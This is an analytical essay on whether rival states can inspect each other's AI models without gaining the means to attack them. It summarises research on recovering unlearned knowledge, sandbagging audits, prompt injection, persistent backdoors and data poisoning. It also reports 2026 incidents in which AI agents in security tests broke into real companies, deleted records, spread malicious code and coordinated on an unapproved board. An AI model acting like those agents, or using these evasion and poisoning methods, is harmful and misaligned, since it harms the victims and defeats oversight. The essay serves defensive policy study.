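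Researchers took Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and used eight unlearning methods to remove biology knowledge that could help someone cause harm. They saved 65 versions from different stages of the process and gave each a multiple-choice test on the subject. Then they tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five changed only the model's input text, and the other six altered its weights or its internal activity while it ran.

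The original model got 70% of the questions right. These are the scores for four of the methods, using the most successful version of each:

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best attack on the input | After the best attack on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An inspector who could only ask questions would have concluded that RR had removed almost all the knowledge, but a little retraining brought most of it back. TAR resisted retraining best, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently.

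Fine-tuning was the most effective way to alter the models. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 versions. It also matched or beat a secret input attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, on 60 versions. No fine-tuning run took more than 16 steps or 128 examples. A single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

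Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, so the models might have learned new material instead of recovering old knowledge. With so few examples, most of the gain seems more likely to have come from recovery. Still, an inspector who alters a copy learns what the model could do after extra work, which may be more than it can do now. A safety inspector may prefer to overestimate, but between rivals, an overestimate could lead A to see a threat in a model that B has honestly tried to make safe.

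Che and colleagues used versions of one small model, so their result may not hold as strongly for the much larger models that rivals would worry about. They also used multiple-choice questions, and answering these is very different from carrying out a cyberattack. Researchers have since built *TamperBench* (2026), a common set of attacks and measurements for comparing how well different models resist alteration.

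A would need either a copy of B's model or permission to train a copy on B's machines. Casper and colleagues call the second arrangement "de facto white-box" access, in which the inspector can run almost any test on the model through an interface but can't take away the weights. OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 in roughly this way. A full version is harder to build because the inspector could reconstruct the weights from some of the internal values it may ask for.

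### Hidden objectives and backdoors

The hardest claim to check is that a model has no hidden behaviours or objectives. An inspector looking for a backdoor doesn't know what triggers it. A model with a hidden objective may behave well whenever good behaviour serves that objective, including during a test.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, a related kind of concealment in which a model hides its true ability during a test. They based their experiment on an earlier game run by Marks and colleagues, but added harmless models designed to look suspicious.

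A red team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model. Two sandbagged on some tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team then had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how each had been trained.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, simple programs that here looked for patterns associated with deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and accusing all three harmless models. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could also fine-tune the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five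 correctly, which is worse than guessing.

The red team beat the question-based tests by training its sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model's answers. The probes did better and correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tests, but they also flagged harmless models that had odd habits. The blue team found it hard to know when to trust the probes.

Fine-tuning worked best. Training on one correct example of how to answer a test question was enough to bring out a sandbagging model's full ability on that test. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Training on different tasks didn't work, so an inspector has to know which ability to look for. A could use this method to learn what B's model can do, but would remain unsure whether B had tried to deceive it, which matters a great deal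 when A is deciding whether B is acting out of fear or aggression.

The experiment covered only ten models, including five from a practice round, and one blue team, so it can't show how often inspectors would fail in general. The red team also trained the models directly to sandbag, which may make them harder to catch than models that learn to do so by accident. That direct training makes the experiment more relevant to rivals, since B could do the same. On the other hand, a model that hides its ability in pursuit of its own goals might resist fine-tuning better than one trained to hide it until given a password.

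Better tools for reading a model's internals could improve the odds. Casper and colleagues give the example of an inspector checking whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. If no program could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be much stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of even-handed answers. Access to the training data would also help an inspector look for planted material, provided B handed over the data it had really used.

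Even developers can't be certain that their own models are aligned. Anthropic has every kind of access to the models it trains, but in its August 2026 *Risk Report* it claims only that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour without the company's knowledge is "very unlikely". It also lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A would have less access than Anthropic and more reason to suspect deliberate concealment, so if it inspects B's model and finds nothing, it may ask for more access.

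### Records and staff

Inspectors also want information that isn't in the model, such as documents, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. Casper and colleagues call access to this material "outside-the-box" access. It can reveal shortcuts in development, and it helps inspectors choose tests that the developer hasn't already run.

Reading a developer's internal documents can change a reviewer's view of its safeguards, without any new access to the weights. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had left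 out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR later had much deeper access to Anthropic. Its staff spent over eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

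This inspection went well by most standards, but it would be hard to repeat between rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR's staff could see that information because they don't build competing models. As the inspector, A would be one of the developers Anthropic was worried about. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny.

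An invited evaluator can usually assume that the documents are genuine, but a rival has to consider forgery and can check them only against other evidence, such as staff interviews or records from the machines.

### Why missile inspectors had an easier task

Arms inspectors have solved a similar problem with much less access. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and inspectors couldn't tell the two apart by looking at them. The missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, which gave off different patterns of neutrons, so inspectors used a neutron detector and didn't have to take the missile apart (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

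The test worked because the Soviet Union couldn't easily change the neutron pattern without changing the warheads. Nothing similar ties a model's behaviour to a physical signal. A model that refuses to launch an attack and one that carries it out can have the same number of weights, run on the same chips and use the same amount of electricity. B could add a backdoor by changing some of the weights, without changing the size of the file. A can use power meters and heat sensors to detect that a model is running, but not to find out what it would do in a war.

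Fujimoto and Benz consider whether researchers could find the equivalent of the neutron pattern inside the model by working out what its internal parts do. They judge that the methods for doing this aren't yet mature enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive. Even if they were, inspectors would need access to the model's internals to use them, whereas the neutron detector stayed outside the missile.

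### When coarse facts are enough

A and B may not need to answer the hardest questions. They could agree to limit the size of their data centres or training runs, then check compliance by counting chips, watching power use and tracking imports. Neither would have to show the other its weights. States have long experience with this kind of monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, uses satellite images to check what governments tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan its inspections.

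Coarse facts can also give early warning. If B needs a large new data centre to train a much more capable model, A can see it being built before the model exists and has time to ask questions. This would remove one of A's strongest reasons for breaking in, the fear that B might surprise it.

The amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. Two models of the same size can be trained to do completely different things, and distillation and better training methods can make a model more capable without more chips. A computing limit low enough to cover every dangerous model today may miss some in a few years unless A and B keep lowering it.

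A limit on new training also doesn't cover models that already exist. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a proposal to monitor only the computing that states use for military AI, much as inspectors monitor nuclear material, but acknowledges that a civilian and a military model can look the same. In the case of A and B, the model that worried A had already finished training. A power meter would have confirmed that B could have trained it, but A would still have wanted to know whether the model could break into other people's software.

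## What the same access lets an attacker do

A copied B's weights to find out whether the model could break into other people's software. The second premise of the restated argument is that anyone who can examine an AI closely enough to check it can also change it or learn how to make it fail. To change B's model, A has to reach the original rather than the copy. To make B's model fail, A needs an input that defeats it and a way to deliver that input.

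Deeper access generally lets an attacker do more damage, and damage that lasts longer. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models, ranks attacks that use a model's internals on this basis and puts retraining the model at the top. The same ranking works fairly well for the four kinds of access that inspectors ask for:

| Access | What an attacker gains | What is still missing | How long the gain lasts |
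|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Inputs that sometimes make the model misbehave | Privacy, since B can see the attempts | Until B changes the model or its filters |
| Read | A copy to attack in private, as often as the attacker likes | Any hold on the original, and a route for the inputs | As long as B uses that model or close relatives, with losses at each retraining |
| Run | A view of the model at work, and perhaps a way to copy or alter it | The power to alter it, if B's barriers hold | Until B finds and removes the program |
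| Write | A model that fails or serves the attacker on cue | Certainty that the change will survive further training | Until B replaces the model or trains the change away |

### Query access

An attacker with query access looks for inputs that make a model do what it shouldn't. A's staff could do this as customers of B's public service, but a model that misbehaves in A's own account does B little harm. B has more to fear from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and the model carries them out when it reads that material for another user.

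*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried such injections against 13 leading models. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model did something harmful and gave the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the whole conversation they were attacking, which real attackers seldom can, so an attacker with a single message would probably succeed less often in practice.

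Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Hoffman cites a calculation by Sven Krasser, chief scientist of the security company CrowdStrike, about a defence that stops 99% of attacks. The chance that at least one of 500 attacks gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or just over 99%. This assumes the attempts are independent, and in practice some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Contestants never beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the competition's 37 main scenarios. But for every model, the number of successes rose roughly in step with the number of attempts.

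*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that a black-box attack, which doesn't use the model's weights, succeeded more often than a white-box attack, which does, even though having the weights should help an attacker. Both were tested on the same small model, Qwen3-4B. The black-box method, in which GPT-5 wrote hidden instructions and improved them after each failure, succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 24% for the white-box method. In a smaller test, the white-box method did at least as well when it tried random changes as when it used the weights to choose them.

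The black-box method did much worse against GPT-5, succeeding about 5% of the time. But when Hofer and colleagues developed four attacks that were each meant to work across many tasks, at least one of the four succeeded on 30% of the tasks, compared with about 14% for attacks tailored to a single task.

Attackers can also practise on other models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the competition's successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest models to fool, worked on Opus. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacking model against one leading model, and it also worked on others it had not been trained against, including GPT-6-Luna. A could therefore learn a good deal about attacking B's model without access to it,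 provided A practised on models at least as hard to fool.

Letting A's inspectors query B's model adds little to this danger if B already sells access to it. The added danger is greater for a military model with no public service, because an inspection might be A's only chance to query it.

### Read access

Hoffman's account of Cylance's antivirus product shows how an attacker can study a model to find ways past it. Researchers at Skylight Cyber used public information to work out how the model classified files, then found strings of characters that could get malicious files past it. When they tried this bypass on 384 malicious files, the model classified 84% of them as harmless, often with high confidence. Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal and said it had fixed the flaw soon after Skylight reported it. A state that found such a flaw in a rival's defences would keep it secret,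 so the advantage could last much longer.

Skylight had to reconstruct how the model worked. An attacker with the weights, which are usually written as θ, can calculate it. The attacker wants an input x that makes some chosen output y as likely as possible, which means finding the x that maximises

p(y | x; θ).

Someone who holds θ can compute this probability and improve the input step by step on their own computers, before B has any sign of an attack.

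Hofer and colleagues' results suggest that the calculation itself may help an attacker less than it sounds, at least against language models that use tools. Working in private probably helps more, because A can also run black-box attacks on its copy thousands of times without anyone noticing the failures or closing its account. A then needs to send B's model only the inputs that worked.

A would find it hard to get the same benefit from another model's weights. Hofer and colleagues took white-box attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven larger models. The attacks succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on three other Qwen3 models, up to 8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks written in ordinary language seem to transfer between models much better than attacks fitted to one set of weights. To use fitted attacks,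 A needs B's weights or those of a closely related model.

### How a copy loses value

Copying the weights doesn't change B's model. To make the original fail, A still has to get a hostile input to it. That may be easy if the model sorts email or scans files, since A can send the input in an email or file. If the model plans operations on a network with no outside connection, A needs an insider or another intrusion.

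By then B may have retrained the model. A found its input using θ, but B now runs θ + δ, where δ is the change from retraining. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *One Leak Away*. They retrained each of eight small open models for five ordinary tasks, such as arithmetic and programming, then tried to make the retrained models answer harmful requests.

A standard white-box attack on a retrained model succeeded on 30% to 70% of requests when the attacker had that model's own weights, depending on which original model it came from. The success rate fell to 9% to 40% when the attacker had only the original's weights. Retraining made many of the attacks fail, though nobody had designed it to. But Tan and colleagues also built an attack meant to survive retraining. It used only the original's weights and versions of the model that an attacker could make from them, and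 it succeeded on 63% to 89% of requests without querying the target beforehand.

In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found something similar with models that read images. An image that defeats a model often stops working after the owner retrains the whole model, so they looked for images that kept working while they randomly shifted some of the copy's weights to imitate many possible values of δ. These images succeeded more than 86% of the time on retrained versions, including some retrained specifically to be safer. The measure of success was fairly generous, requiring only that the model begin its reply as the attacker wanted and not refuse. When the researchers used the images with prompts designed to draw out toxic text, about half the replies were toxic.

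B also has the old weights, an advantage that these experiments mostly leave out. If it knows what A copied, it can work out attacks on that version and train the current model to resist them. *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports that for speech recognition this protected a retrained model much better than the usual practice of training a model against attacks on its current version. B therefore doesn't need to know exactly which weaknesses A found, as long as it knows about the theft. However, the method may not work as well for a model that writes software.

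The evidence on whether attacks still work on entirely new versions is mixed. Dziemian and colleagues' collection of attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Contestants had developed some of those attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with little adjustment, but it didn't measure how often.

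A newer model can also be easier to attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that one automated attack succeeded 5.0% of the time on Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1, largely because the newer model refused fewer requests outright. It concludes that developers have to test each version separately. An attacker with an old copy also has to test the new version, and can't do so without access to it.

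Even if B changes nothing, A can't be sure that an attack will work when it matters. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same models, many failed the second time. A stolen copy is therefore more useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly than to one who needs a particular system to fail at a particular moment.

### Run access

The risk from run access is the hardest to rate because it depends on what else a program on B's machines can reach. A program that only counts working chips can't do much to a model, while one that can reach the model's memory might copy or alter the model. Between these extremes, a program might be able to watch the model at work. This would show A what a copy of the weights leaves out, such as the filters around the model, the tools it can use and the material it reads each day. A could use this to get a hostile input to the model.

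A could also learn how B trains its models. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) imagine a 2028 attack on an American company whose AI writes software for much of the country. Chinese operatives steal several engineers' login details, gain lasting access to the company's network and learn how it filters its training data. They then add material that will pass those filters to public code repositories. The company collects this material for its next model, which ends up with a backdoor even though the operatives only studied the company's systems.

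The scenario is invented, but an outsider has already poisoned a model through public data. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator placed text in public repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safeguards. Pliny did this without access to DeepSeek's machines, so a developer can't prevent such attacks just by turning inspectors away. Inspecting the filters would still make such attacks easier, because the attacker would know in advance what would get through.

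A loses its view of B's systems when B finds the program and removes it. What A has learned about the filters stays useful until B changes them, and B may have no reason to change them if it never finds the program.

### Write access

An attacker with write access can decide what the flaw will be and what triggers it. The attacker may not need a way to send the model an input, because the trigger can be something the target will supply in its ordinary work. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the model writes faulty code whenever it recognises signs that it is working on American software. An attacker who just makes the model worse overall is more likely to be discovered, since ordinary performance tests would probably reveal the decline.

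An attacker can create a backdoor by changing the training data. Hoffman describes an early experiment on a model that classified files as harmless or malicious. After researchers tampered with 1% of its training data, the model misjudged 97% of the malicious files that carried a particular mark.

For a large language model, 1% of the training data would be an enormous amount of text. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens. At 1,680 tokens per document, an attacker would have to plant about 1.5 million documents to control 1% of that. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that far fewer would do. Their team, drawn mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted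 documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, the planted text was

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

of the training data. Larger models train on more text, but the attacker doesn't need to plant more to keep up.

Souly and colleagues' backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a finished product. In a related experiment, a backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training on clean data.

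*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives clean later training, using models with up to 4 billion parameters. The more effective of two designs survived in the final 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter models, and it worked better in larger models. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests and produced the harmful output in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent. However, the poison made up 0.1% of the training data, a much larger share than 250 documents would be, so the experiment doesn't show that a backdoor planted with so few documents would survive.

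According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), the way an attacker trains a backdoor into a model can also affect how well it survives later training. So B can't assume that routine retraining will remove a backdoor if A planned for that retraining.

Mixing clean data with poisoned data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the poisoned data consisted of 5,000 lists of numbers.

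The researchers told a model to answer only in German, then had it write lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them still answered in English. The researchers then trained a new copy on the same lists mixed with 100,000 others, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

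The explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task, continuing a list of numbers, and the name. Training on those examples alone can't separate the two. The clean examples contain the task without the hidden behaviour, which leaves the name as the thing that goes with it. Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for L, the share of the behaviour that the model picks up:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

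Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 0.76.

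Someone who vets a batch of data by training a model on that batch alone could therefore pass it as harmless. The effect was smaller in a test with harmful behaviour, where the share of misaligned answers rose from 7% to 16%. Clarke and colleagues mostly fine-tuned small models, so nobody yet knows how much the effect matters when a company trains a large model from scratch.

An attacker who can edit the weights directly doesn't need to tamper with the training data. Some planted backdoors may be undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives a proof for certain simple models, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to practical image classifiers. If a standard assumption about computational difficulty holds, no efficient test could find the backdoor in these classifiers, even with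 access to all the weights.

### Which inspections confer subversion

An inspection gives A everything it needs to subvert B's AI only if A can alter something B will go on using, such as the deployed model or the training data for the next one. None of the five claims A might want to check requires this. To find out what a model could be made to do, A has to retrain a copy, which leaves the original unchanged. As long as B keeps the two apart, permission to alter the copy gives A little more power over the original than read-only access would.

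Reading alone still gives A part of what it needs, and how much depends on where B's model gets its inputs. If the model reads email from strangers or scans files from the internet, A can test attacks on its copy and send the best ones to the original. The second premise is then nearly true even if the inspector changes nothing. If the model runs on an isolated network and B retrains it often, a copy is much less useful for subversion, though B has still lost a valuable secret.

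Checks that never touch the model, such as counting chips or measuring power, give A no way to change how the model behaves. Being able to question the model gives A some help, mainly if outsiders couldn't do so before. A program on B's machines could do anything from counting chips to giving A full control, so B would have to judge each program by what it can access.

The premise is therefore too strong for inspections in which B controls what the inspector can touch, but it fits covert inspections better. A's operators wanted only a copy, but if the account they used could also change files, they could have altered the original during the same intrusion.

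## Whether the target can tell inspection from preparation for attack

When B finds traces of A's intrusion, it needs to know who broke in, what they can now do to its model, and what they intend. Intent is the hardest to establish, because B has to infer it mostly from who the intruder is and what they did. The third premise of the restated argument is that B can't tell whether A was checking the model or preparing to subvert it.

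### Who broke in and what they can now do

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had to answer the same questions in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) had run an entire intrusion into the company's systems. The agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several groups of internal machines over a weekend. Staff used a language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days.

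They found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but they saw no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets. They rebuilt the affected machines, began replacing credentials, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. They still didn't know who was responsible or which model the agent ran on.

Five days after the breach of Hugging Face was disclosed, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out during a test of their hacking ability, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Even then, the two companies gave different accounts of how the models got in. OpenAI (2026) later added that its models had got into four accounts on other services and had used one of them as a relay. An investigator who traced the breach to that account might have blamed its owner.

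B can find out whether anyone has changed its model's weights if it made a cryptographic commitment to the model before the intrusion and kept the record out of the intruder's reach. This gives it more confidence on that point than most victims of hacking have. The check doesn't cover the training data unless B made a commitment to that as well, and it can't show what A might do with a copy of the model.

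B's doubts about the copy could harm B even if A does nothing more. Hoffman points out that an attacker may not need to break a defensive model if it can destroy the defender's confidence in that model. If B switches its model off because it can't rule out that A has found a fatal flaw, B loses the model's protection, whatever A intended.

### What the traces reveal about intent

B can look for five signs of what A was trying to do:

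| Sign | Why an inspector might leave it | Why an attacker might leave it | How well it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied files | To test the model | To search the model for weaknesses | Hardly at all |
| Altered files | By accident, or to hide the break-in | To plant a backdoor or make the model fail | Well, if B can find the change |
| A lasting foothold | To check the next model too | To be able to strike later | A little |
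| Choice of target | The system holds evidence about the AI | Damage to the system would hurt B | Well for some systems, badly for the model itself |
| Prior notice | To show that the visit is harmless | To appear harmless | Fairly well, but a covert inspector can't give it |

Copying is a weak sign partly because an inspector and an attacker want the same file. B may learn more from what else A took. A list of the mailboxes the model reads, for example, would be more suspicious than a folder of test results. But an inspector may also want to know which filters surround the model, and that information is just as useful to an attacker.

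Hoffman argues that if someone can learn how to defeat a defensive model just by interacting with it, states may come to treat any interaction as possible preparation for an attack. A's questions to B's model could then look threatening even if A took no files and never accessed the weights.

Prior notice would be better evidence that A intends only to inspect, since a saboteur needs surprise. But an honest inspector also gains from surprise, so A has a reason to come unannounced even if it means no harm. A can explain itself after B catches it, but a hostile rival would give the same explanation.

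### How much each sign should change B's mind

Suppose B starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that A is hostile. Suppose also that 90% of hostile rivals would break into B's network, and so would 60% of rivals who only want to defend themselves. These numbers are only for illustration. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(hostile | intrusion) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 14%.

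The intrusion barely changes B's estimate, because defensive rivals also break in so often. If only 6% of them did, the same intrusion would raise the estimate to about 63%. So the stronger Buchanan's case that defenders gain from breaking in, the less B should infer from an intrusion about A's intentions.

Alteration is different because it can be much stronger evidence of hostility. If B finds a change to its model that a hostile rival would be ten times as likely to make as a defensive one, the odds that A is hostile rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%. The factor of ten already accounts for the break-in, since A couldn't have altered the model without getting in.

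Suppose 30% of hostile rivals would break in and alter something and 60% would break in and alter nothing, compared with 3% and 57% of defensive rivals. If B knows that a break-in altered nothing, its estimate of the chance that the rival is hostile should barely change from what it was before the break-in, because the two kinds of rival are almost equally likely to break in and alter nothing.

| What B learns | How much likelier from a hostile rival | Estimate, starting from 10% | Estimate, starting from 50% |
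|---|---|---|---|
| A broke in | 1.5 times | 14% | 60% |
| A broke in and altered the model | 10 times | 53% | 91% |
| A broke in and certainly altered nothing | 1.05 times | 10% | 51% |
| A broke in, and a search that misses half of all alterations found none | 1.3 times | 12% | 56% |

The last column might describe B during a crisis. Unless B finds an alteration, its conclusion depends mostly on its earlier opinion of A, which fits Buchanan's view that leaders judge intrusions largely by how much they trust the intruder. Even a low estimate could be reason enough for B to act, such as a 14% chance that a hostile state has a copy of the model guarding B's military network.

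### The Volt Typhoon intrusions

American agencies have inferred hostile preparation from intrusions that did no visible damage. Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the United States government links to the Chinese state. In a joint advisory in February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned that the group had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, and that their behaviour didn't fit ordinary spying.

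The agencies based this judgement on the hackers' choice of targets and their conduct inside the networks. A water company holds few secrets that a foreign government would want. Once inside, the hackers did little except explore the networks and keep their stolen credentials up to date, which suggested that they wanted lasting access more than information.

China denied responsibility. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials, at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. American officials took these indirect remarks as an admission and a warning. If they were right, the intruders were preparing for a war that China might never fight. Neither "hostile" nor "defensive" describes such a plan well, and B would face the same problem if A wanted to be able to sabotage B's model but hoped never to do so.

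The agencies' method would work less well for B, because A's interest in the weights reveals little about whether A is inspecting them or preparing to attack. The method could also lead B to mistake inspection for preparation. If A broke into the local power grid only to measure B's electricity use, it would be in the kind of network that made the agencies suspect Volt Typhoon of preparing an attack.

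### When AI models broke into outside companies during tests

In 2026 several AI developers discovered that their models had attacked real organisations during security tests. The developers hadn't chosen the victims and had no dispute with them, so the incidents show what an intrusion can look like when nobody behind it is hostile.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises that Irregular, an outside testing company, helped run. In each exercise, a Claude model's task was to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

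In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company online, copied its data and credentials, and continued after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic later reported that the model had also deleted records. Meta's Muse Spark model got into another company's systems through the same fault in Irregular's setup. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) cites a report that Muse Spark changed the victim's internal system.

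Alteration was B's best sign of hostility, but here it came from tests whose developers meant no harm. If states use AI agents for inspection, A could tell an agent to copy B's weights and touch nothing else, and the agent might still delete something. If such accidents were common enough that a hostile rival was only three times as likely to alter something as one that wasn't hostile, finding an alteration would raise B's estimate that A is hostile from 10% to 25%, instead of 53%.

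Nobody knows how common they would be. When Anthropic simulated a similar exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. But those models were told to attack something, so an agent told only to inspect might behave better.

The choice of target was also misleading. During another exercise, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The code was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a scanner at a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. A security company is an obvious target for a hostile state, because access to it might help an attacker reach its customers. Mythos 5 reached this one only because the company routinely installs new packages to check them.

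A third model scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In that company's logs, this might have looked like an attacker who got in and then waited.

### How the developers' intentions became known

The victims didn't work out what had happened in Anthropic's first three cases, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic could reach at first had noticed anything. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and found the three incidents by searching records of 141,006 test runs. The earliest of the three was in April, and Anthropic told Irregular and the victims on 27 July. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed.

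Google's case also took months to become public. The company learned at the end of July about intrusions that had taken place in May, and felt it didn't have to disclose them publicly (The Irish Times, 2026, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*). It confirmed the details in September, after The Wall Street Journal had published them (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Gemini reportedly took no information. Google had been one of the few AI developers that hadn't disclosed such an incident (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

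Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself but needed OpenAI to explain the motive. OpenAI said that its models had been trying to steal the answers to a test of hacking ability, which they had inferred Hugging Face might store. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

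Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, accepted OpenAI's explanation the day it was given, saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". About five weeks later, outside investigators who had spent six days at OpenAI reported that the agents had coordinated the hack on a shared message board that OpenAI hadn't approved (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

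The evidence about intent therefore came mainly from the intruding side's records. It was easy to believe because the companies cooperated with their victims, and because Irregular could confirm that Meta's case had the same cause as Anthropic's. A rival state would probably not open its records, and B would suspect forgery if it did. A government caught breaking in on purpose can now also plausibly claim that it was an accident in a test.

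The developers' good intentions don't fully explain the models' behaviour. In July Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that claim because the claim had relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning. Its researchers had since rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

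Anthropic had the complete transcripts, could rerun the models and could examine their internal activity, yet it changed its explanation within weeks. It then agreed to give METR access for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. If an AI agent broke into B's network, B would have only its own logs from which to judge both what the agent's owner wanted and what the agent was likely to do.

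### Whether leaving the model alone shows good intent

A could object that its operators acted as peaceful inspectors would, because they could have altered B's model but only copied it.

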